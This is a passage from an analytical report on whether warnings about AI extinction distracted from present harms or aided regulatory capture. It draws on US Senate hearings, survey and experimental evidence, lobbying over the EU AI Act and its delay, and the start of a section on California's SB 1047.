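Witnesses and senators also tended to treat the technology as unstoppable. Senator Cory Booker and William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, compared it to a genie that nobody could put back in the bottle. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen".

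Leach calls the remaining assumption AI nationalism, the belief that American companies were building AI that served American values and should be regulated lightly. IBM's representative asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses instead of rules for the technology itself. Senator Chris Coons worried that China wanted AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party.

Leach argues that these ideas obscured present harms and that industry witnesses did the most to spread them. Leach counts ten of the sixteen participants as industry representatives, but elsewhere gives the number of witnesses as 21, in which case ten would be slightly under half. The table of witnesses also lists some academics, including Bengio, as partly industry. Leach looked for industry-friendly ideas and quotes examples without counting how often they occurred, so the study cannot show how much time the senators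 spent on each danger.

Even so, Leach's analysis fits poorly with the claim that extinction warnings distract from AI's present harms. Leach argues that senators overlooked scams, discrimination and environmental damage because they expected great benefits from AI and thought it inevitable. Fear of extinction plays almost no part in that explanation. Blumenthal took the fear seriously but still ruled out the remedy that the letter's signatories wanted.

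### How critics make the case

Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies agreed to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do the reverse by talking about a future danger so large that present harms look small beside it, and suggesting that only the people who build the systems can control them. Kayser-Bril says that until 2023, policymakers who discussed the risks of AI meant proven ones, such as discrimination.

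In October 2016, the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* had already mentioned the fear that superintelligent machines could drive humanity extinct, although it advised that such worries should have little effect on current policy. Kayser-Bril describes a sequence of events without evidence that one caused the next, and thinks a secret agreement among executives unlikely. The essay also observes that the nuclear industry always played down the chance of a catastrophe. This could equally suggest that companies with dangerous products expect to lose by admitting the danger.

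Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made a more careful version of the argument in Undark, a science magazine. Calo knew many of the people who had signed the one-sentence statement and believed that most of them were sincere, but he thought the industry would gain from it in two ways. First, talk of extinction advertises the technology by making it seem important. Second, companies can respond to the risk of extinction cheaply, with white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, while reducing bias, job losses and energy use would cost their shareholders substantial sums. Calo accepted that society could in theory attend to both kinds of danger, but thought that in practice there would not be enough money and attention for both.

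*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how extinction warnings could distract from other problems. It argues that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. Rules written for a rogue superintelligence may also suit other problems badly. Limits on the open release of models, for example, might make sense against an AI that escapes human control but hinder efforts to promote transparency or prevent monopolies. The essay accepts continued research on extinction risk and objects only to making it a global priority. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, whose AI chief had signed the statement the essay criticises.

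None of these essays contains data on whether attention to present harms fell.

### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each sample was balanced for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

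One group in each experiment read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be if they occurred.

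The table shows the average change in ratings among people who had read about extinction, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. They had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
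|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made readers more worried about catastrophe. Their concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and considered present harms more likely.

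Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair reading. The critics have some support from the May experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms almost half a point lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after adjustment (p = 0.051). But the drop did not recur in the larger June experiment, where the estimate was slightly positive.

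The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a person who reads about extinction stops caring about bias. They are much weaker evidence about institutions. Participants saw five headlines on one occasion, while the public debate has gone on for years. They also rated each danger separately and could rate them all highly, but a committee chair who grants one subject a hearing has to refuse another. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure what legislators put on their agendas, what foundations funded or what editors printed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes the same reservation, setting the experiments beside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Hoes was similarly careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks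 More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks did not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). The messages covered six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, though respondents aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

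The finding that extinction moved people least comes from campaigners who take the risk seriously and had no obvious wish for that result. They now recommend talking about jobs and children to build support for AI regulation, including rules against catastrophe. If that works, concern about present harms will help the people who fear extinction, which is nearly the opposite of what critics predicted. Because extinction warnings leave most people unmoved, they are unlikely to have distracted the public much from present harms. They might still have distracted officials, some of whom heard them from executives in person.

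### Laws, money and searches

For institutions the evidence is more indirect. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the distraction claim as a formal argument so that they could check each part. (Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper also comes partly from an interested party.) Their version has two premises:

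1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.
2. If talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each of the four effects in the first premise exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

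Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

The paper's reply about executives is probably its best part. Technology executives are prominent in debates about AI policy, but the heads of tobacco and energy companies were also prominent in debates about their own industries, and they usually minimised the danger. Companies may be prominent because of their existing money and position, whatever they say about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues add that the statement's signatories included many academics and campaigners with no such corporate interest. They accept that executives who push for self-regulation can divert attention from present harms, but see this as normal behaviour in profit-making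 industries.

Swoboda and colleagues offer only anecdotes about whether companies steer discussion towards the future. In February 2024 Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company withdrew the feature. That July, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about risks. The Google case shows a company responding to an embarrassment, and the OpenAI complaint concerns secrecy, so neither shows what companies emphasised when they met legislators. They also argue that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened people tend to ask for more of it.

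The policy record offers little support for critics' claim that extinction warnings distract from AI's current harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of such warnings, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models.

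Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that the amount of attention is not always fixed. They accept that there are some trade-offs. For instance, a developer that spends its effort on removing bias from training data may do little to prevent extinction.

A 2023 analysis of public attention, by an author who works in AI governance and is closer to the extinction camp, compared Google searches before and after the spring warnings. Searches for most of the AI ethics advocates and organisations it covered were about as common afterwards, or more common. In a simple statistical model, greater interest in extinction was associated with somewhat less interest in copyright and somewhat more in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Funding also continued. The Ford Foundation gave the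 league $1.33 million in August 2023, more than twice its 2021 grant. At the Bletchley summit, however, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction.

This is weak evidence, as the analysis acknowledged. The model assumes that no hidden factor affected both kinds of search, and foundations often decide on grants months in advance. No one can observe how many hearings or grants present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Still, neither the essays by Kayser-Bril and Calo nor the *Noema* essay identifies a budget that shrank or a bill that stalled because of talk of extinction.

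### What AI researchers believe

Many critics also suspect that company leaders who warn of extinction are not sincere. The blogger Scott Alexander replied to these critics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), after AI companies had begun to call for a slowdown. He argues that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried as those with ties.

Alexander's main evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. By Alexander's account, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Seventy-two per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

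The previous survey in the series gave lower numbers. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asking about extinction in several ways. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered the wording Alexander quotes gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The gap indicates that a minority chose very high figures. A median of 5 per cent also means that fewer than half answered 10 per cent or more. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), summarising the same survey, report that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. If Alexander's figure is right, either opinion shifted a good deal in a year or the two samples differed.

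Extinction appears to be a minor concern in a much larger survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The survey received usable answers from 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Only 3 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 per cent, followed by misuse (10), misinformation (9) and job losses (7). Eighty-seven per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them.

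O'Donovan and colleagues object to how the other surveys ask about extinction. They say that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they could foresee the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They also note that AI Impacts, the organisation behind those surveys, focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports similar criticism. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that people underrate its method because they misunderstand it.

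Both sets of results can be true. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance may worry more about fraud, which is certain to happen. The 3 per cent also looks less small given that no worry attracted more than 11 per cent, and that O'Donovan and colleagues counted fears about alignment and control separately, at 4 per cent. About one in 13 of the people they invited took part, so their sample may not be typical. Opinion may also have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

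These numbers do not compare outsiders with company staff, so they do not establish Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned". They do show that many people with no AI company to promote consider extinction a real possibility, though for most of them it is not the greatest worry.

### Sincere belief and selective attention

Alexander's other argument is about timing. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei did not work in technology. A 62-page record of the conversation survives. In a 2017 interview, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei worried that competing developers would neglect safety.

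Altman's warnings are nearly as old. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an article on what technology executives have said about extinction, quotes a February 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". This is weaker evidence against a commercial motive than Amodei's record, because within months Altman was helping to set up OpenAI, whose founders promised to make AI safe.

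Some people have also given up money or position to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces Coxon's message that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone, and that this is "not a marketing stunt".

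If extinction talk were good for business, more executives would probably use it. The article on technology executives found that Musk was the only serving head of a very large technology company to say outright that AI could end humanity. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" about human-level AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. These companies' businesses differ from OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Nvidia sells chips to every developer and would lose from any slowdown, and Meta had released models openly, which fear of misuse could have stopped. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of executives' beliefs from that of their business interests, but it rules out an industry-wide strategy of warning about extinction.

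Sincerity is only a partial answer to the critics, however. Like investors, editors and senators can pick people whose honest opinions suit them when deciding whom to quote or invite. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that the media amplify a few technology leaders and prominent scientists while the public hears little from working researchers. Their 3 per cent figure is consistent with that complaint, given how much coverage extinction received in 2023.

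The events of 2023 give this view some support. The heads of the leading companies signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which required nothing of them, but not the letter calling for a pause in their work. Von der Leyen repeated the statement, and Blumenthal dismissed the pause. The warning seems to have spread most easily in the form that required the least of those who accepted it. Interest need not be the only reason, since the Center had kept its statement short to make it easy for worried people to speak up.

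Commercial pressure may also have softened the warnings. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press to sound sensible, and express more fear in private. Altman's public statements grew milder as OpenAI grew. In November 2023, six months after signing the statement on extinction, he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". His September 2024 essay about the future of AI did not mention extinction, and the only drawback it specified was upheaval in the labour market.

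## The EU AI Act and lobbying over general-purpose models

While the US Congress held hearings on AI in 2023, the European Union was already negotiating a binding law with fines. The AI Act took more than three years to draft. Its amendments, meeting records and position papers let readers compare what companies and governments said about the dangers of AI with what they asked legislators to write. Those who wanted lighter rules mostly argued that strict ones would leave Europe behind in a valuable industry, and they said little about catastrophe.

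### Rules for uses, and models without a fixed use

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) describes rules that vary with risk, including some prohibitions and conformity checks adapted from EU product safety law. A manufacturer has to show that a lift is safe before selling it, and the developer of software that ranks job applicants would have to do something similar.

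*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes the risk levels in the final law. The Act prohibits a few practices, such as social scoring. It places heavy duties on high-risk systems, which can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Limited-risk systems must meet transparency rules, and most others face no special duties. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

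This scheme works well for a product with a known purpose, but the same language model can write poems and screen CVs. Legislators had to decide whether the heavy duties should fall on the company that built the model or on the one that turned it into a recruitment tool. The 2021 proposal left this unresolved. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 surprised European policymakers and led them to add a parallel set of rules for general-purpose AI. But member states were already discussing general-purpose systems earlier that year, and OpenAI complained to the Commission about the idea five months before the release.

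### What "systemic risk" means

The final Act, in force since August 2024, requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

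The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, rights or society, and it must be able to spread widely through products built on the models. The Act's introductory text mentions loss of human control, cyberattacks and help with chemical and biological weapons, alongside discrimination and disinformation, so the term covers catastrophic risk and some present harms.

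The law presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, to train a model. A common estimate of this number is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on some 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold. A provider above the line can argue that its model is not dangerous after all, and the Commission can designate models below it or change the number.

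Computing power is a crude measure of danger, since better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, but it is easy to check. Using it also counts against the capture claim, because the heaviest duties then fall on companies that could spend tens of millions of dollars on a single training run.

### OpenAI's requests in 2022

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents that TIME obtained from the Commission under freedom of information rules. Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the official record, they were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that the employees did not explain what good regulation would look like.

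OpenAI sent the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states, a seven-page white paper that September. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company argued, though it accepted that people could use the model in high-risk ways. It opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for authentic human work, and thought labeling such content was enough. It wanted to exempt minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions that a person would then check. OpenAI also asked to be allowed to update its systems quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment, and allowing this could well have made the public safer.

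The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave OpenAI much of what it had sought. It did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it left out the amendment on human-like content. It created a separate category of "foundation models" with fewer duties, which OpenAI told TIME it had supported. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, said that a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". He also complained that the company boasted about its safety measures but objected when legislators proposed making such measures a legal minimum.

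The requests came before the changes, which is better evidence of influence than a simple match between a law and an interest. It isn't proof, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing, and some legislators may have found the argument convincing because a company that builds a hiring tool knows how its customers will use it, while the developer of the underlying model cannot test every possible use. But a small software firm cannot inspect a model it rents from OpenAI, so it may be unable to correct faults that only the developer could find.

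Critics saw a contradiction between this lobbying and Altman's request to the Senate for a licensing agency. OpenAI could honestly have held both positions, because most of the documented lobbying took place in 2022 and concerned GPT-3, while Altman's proposal of May 2023 was for much more capable systems. But that same month Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a warning he soon withdrew. Faced with an actual bill, OpenAI wanted less regulation than its public statements suggested. Nothing in Perrigo's account suggests that OpenAI used the danger of extinction to win favourable rules in Brussels.

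### Three governments and Mistral

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on a common text. By autumn 2023 negotiators were discussing stricter requirements for the most powerful models. In mid-November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards describing what their models could do, with no penalties at first. They argued that the risk lay in how people used AI, not in the technology itself, which was also the reasoning behind the 2021 proposal.

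About two weeks earlier, all three had signed a declaration at the Bletchley summit that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Governments, like companies, can be more willing to acknowledge a danger than to accept binding rules about it.

The French and German governments' interest was largely industrial. France had Mistral, a start-up founded in Paris that spring, and Germany had Aleph Alpha, and both governments hoped for European alternatives to American models. After negotiators reached a deal in December, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. The governments were right that such rules were untested, and that start-ups had fewer lawyers than Google to handle compliance.

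Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the Act should go back to product safety and regulate applications. Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, became a shareholder in Mistral and an adviser to it. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites him as an example of the "revolving door" between government and industry. O had also backed an open letter in June 2023 in which more than 150 European executives warned that Parliament's version of the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness.

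These connections gave Mistral access, but they do not prove that it wrote French policy. Macron had wanted a national AI industry for years before Mistral existed, and Germany and Italy had their own reasons. The three governments also lost the main dispute, because the December agreement included binding duties and the computing threshold. They may have had more success over compliance, since the Act lets companies meet those duties by following a code of practice.

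Mistral's position doesn't fit the capture claim well. All the models it had published by then were far below the threshold, so the heaviest duties would have fallen on OpenAI and Google. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals should have welcomed those duties. Mistral may have expected to cross the threshold itself, or disliked the lighter duties that applied to everyone. In February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled because they had heard that lighter rules would help Europe depend less on American companies.

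### Who signed the code of practice

The Act describes the duties of model developers in general terms and leaves the details to the code. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published the code in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for models with systemic risk, safety and security. Signatories to the safety chapter must always examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

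Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code that summer, although Google said it worried the rules would slow Europe down. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions overreach.

These choices are limited evidence of sincerity, because the Act binds every provider whether or not it signs. But xAI's choice gives some support to critics such as Calo, who expect companies to find duties about future catastrophe less burdensome than duties about present harms. A developer can add a biological weapons test to its safety team's work, whereas a copyright dispute may threaten the data its products depend on.

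Birhane and colleagues also report Cabrera, Caroli and Harris's criticism that successive drafts weakened the code until its protections for human rights were optional. This change is probably the best institutional evidence for the distraction claim in the history of the Act, because the final code requires companies to consider loss of control in every case but gives them more discretion over discrimination. Concern about catastrophe may not have caused the change, however, since companies wanted a shorter list of duties in general. Defenders of the code could also answer that the Act's rules on high-risk uses dealt with discrimination, though this became less convincing once the EU postponed those rules.

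### The delay

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-machine maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend the Act's main remaining obligations for two years. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. Four months later, the Commission proposed a pause for high-risk systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology laws. It presented the proposal as part of a programme to strengthen competitiveness and reduce regulatory burdens.

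The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
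| Ban on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The regulation attributes the delay to technical standards, national authorities and testing arrangements not being ready on time. A standard translates a legal phrase such as "appropriate accuracy" into measurements, and a company that follows an approved one can presume that it complies with the law. Without standards, each company has to work out for itself what the law requires and may find out later that it guessed wrong. The regulation says that this made compliance more burdensome than expected.

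Independent evidence supports this explanation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that only three of the 27 member states had named both of the required national authorities by early 2025. Many states then missed the August deadline for doing so, according to Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, whom Armangau (2025) quotes in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*. Taidi added that the system could not fully function until those authorities existed. Her account is more credible than the same complaint from a software company because the TIC Council represents companies that would earn money from assessing AI systems under the Act, so it had reason to want the rules to start on time.

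Industry's role in the delay is harder to judge. Companies asked for a pause, and the Commission refused, then granted part of what they wanted. Corrosive capture could explain this, but so could officials discovering during the autumn that the standards would not be ready. Birhane and colleagues cite investigations that found industry had outsized influence over the development of the standards, though this does not establish that anyone slowed the work on purpose.

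Consumer groups thought the Commission had gone too far. Armangau quotes Agustín Reyna of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who called the proposal deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". Peter Norwood of Finance Watch warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay but wanted bolder changes, and complained that the Commission had not raised the "outdated" computing threshold for systemic risk.

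PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that members of Parliament wrote fixed dates into the text, which made the postponement more predictable, and proposed the ban on apps that undress people in photographs. Several other changes, including lower maximum fines for medium-sized companies, favoured smaller firms and so did little to protect the largest developers from competition.

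The final regulation also strengthened enforcement in some respects. It put the Commission's AI Office in charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can carry out inspections and fine a company that disobeys up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day. Large companies may prefer one regulator in Brussels to 27 national ones, but lobbyists with full control of the text would probably not have asked for those penalties.

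### Counting influence in news reports

The history of one law is not enough to judge how common such lobbying is. Birhane and colleagues looked more widely, searching news articles for signs of industry influence. They drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms of capture" from earlier research and press reports, and sorted them into five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then read 100 articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms.

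The team drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 on regulation and capture that researchers had collected in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around four events: the Bletchley summit and the final negotiations over the AI Act in late 2023 and early 2024, and the later summits in South Korea and France. To find them, the team filtered 24,629 Google News results for Reuters articles with words such as "OpenAI", "Musk" and "AI Act" in the headline, selected 181 that appeared relevant to AI regulation, and took the 75 from these. According to a summary on the website of Birhane's laboratory, all 100 articles in the sample dated from around the four events, but the paper makes this claim only for the 75 Reuters reports.

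The two samples gave rather different results.

| | Team's own collection (25 articles) | Reuters (75 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of capture mechanisms | 79 | 170 |
| Average per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles mentioning lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles mentioning the revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24% | 13% |
| Complaints about red tape | 28% | 11% |
| Appeals to competitiveness | 24% | 8% |

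Influence over public debate and evasion of law were the most frequent groups. Evasion included ignoring copyright, privacy, competition or labour law, or interpreting it in disputed ways. Forty-nine articles contained an argument that served to justify capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 per cent of all articles), followed by red tape (15 per cent), the national interest (including warnings about losing an AI race) and competitiveness (12 per cent). Governments often repeated such arguments. In eight articles, officials adopted the industry's way of describing an issue and competitiveness appeared as a justification.

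Two people read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion. One reader had counted a partnership between Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the government, and the team later dropped the label. This is a reasonable way to develop new categories, but initial agreement was low, so another team might have reached a total quite different from 249.

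The study also defines "capture" broadly, counting conference sponsorship and complaints about unfair rules whether or not a regulator changed anything. By Carpenter's standard, these are signs of attempted capture rather than proof of capture. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not measure how far capture occurs or what effect the mechanisms have. News reports are also poorly suited to measuring this, because reporters write about public quarrels and lawsuits more readily than about a quiet meeting that changed a clause, and a failed campaign may receive more coverage than a successful one. That could explain why lobbying appears in only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles, although companies lobbied heavily over the AI Act throughout. By contrast, the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named lobbying as one of the main channels of influence.

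The study is more useful as a record of public arguments. None of the 11 recurring arguments it identifies appeals to catastrophe, even though its sample covers the Bletchley summit, where extinction was a prominent topic. The study's design may partly explain this, since its readers were looking for justifications of capture and most of the arguments they recorded oppose regulation. But the readers described the arguments in their own words, so they could have recorded a company using fear of catastrophe to win favourable rules.

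### Safety research as a reason to wait

Companies can also use safety work to argue for lighter rules. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) borrows a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 about software that reduces the legal burden on its makers. Some technologies help a company avoid existing rules. Synthetic data, for example, imitates real records, so a company can argue that privacy law does not apply to it. Other technologies help a company influence future rules, and Yew and Judge put open-source releases, model evaluations and alignment techniques in this group.

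In its response to the draft AI Act, Google told the Commission that technologies protecting users' privacy would make it difficult to give regulators direct access to data. It also asked for open-source software to be excluded from the law because such software is important to innovation. The final Act exempts open-source systems unless they fall under the rules on prohibited, high-risk or certain transparency-related uses.

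Developers promise to add safeguards if evaluations show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, which assumes that these tests are reliable. But when governments consider binding rules, the same companies call the science of testing "nascent" and ask for more research first. Yew and Judge argue that this research then makes the voluntary promises look more rigorous, which strengthens the case for letting the companies regulate themselves.

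They do not say that the technologies fail to protect people, or that companies developed them in bad faith. Both statements about testing can also be true, since a test may be good enough to justify caution inside a company but too unreliable to decide whether the company should be fined. A company's position is more suspect if the company never says what evidence would make the tests ready for legal use.

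Voluntary testing did not keep binding rules out of the AI Act, which now requires evaluations of models with systemic risk. The code of practice asks developers for written safety frameworks much like those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, so these companies had less to change than a developer without a framework. The former congressional staffer described this advantage to Wei and colleagues, though it is small here because the duty applies only to the largest models.

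### Competitiveness and catastrophe

AlgorithmWatch, where Kayser-Bril works, takes a different view of what companies gain from talk about the future. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that concern about superintelligence suits AI companies because it draws attention to risks that do not threaten their present business. They reason that companies will keep profiting as long as AI stays under control, and that profits will no longer matter if it escapes.

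The Act's timetable gives this argument some support. Duties aimed partly at catastrophe have applied since August 2025, while the main protections for people who suspect that software unfairly rejected their job application will not apply until December 2027. But the stated reasons for the delay were missing standards and the cost of compliance, not the risk of extinction. The standards for high-risk systems were still unfinished in the summer of 2025, when developers of general-purpose models already had a code to follow.

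Industry also opposed the duties aimed at catastrophe. The CCIA wanted to raise the threshold that triggers them, and Meta refused to sign the code that explains them. France, Germany and Italy had tried to keep binding rules for powerful models out of the law. If talk of catastrophe had been the industry's preferred way to get convenient regulation, its lobbyists would probably have defended this part of the Act.

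They relied instead on competitiveness, an argument that deserves the same scrutiny as a warning about extinction. Compliance is costly, and it burdens a start-up more than Microsoft. But American companies already led in general-purpose AI when the Commission's proposal did not yet address such models, and the rules for them did not apply until 2025. The Act therefore cannot have created Europe's lag, though the prospect of strict rules may have put off some investors.

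## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

California's SB 1047 dealt almost entirely with catastrophic risk and included penalties, so it is a better test of the capture claim than the EU's law, which was a long law about products with a few duties on catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

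### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent over $10 million.

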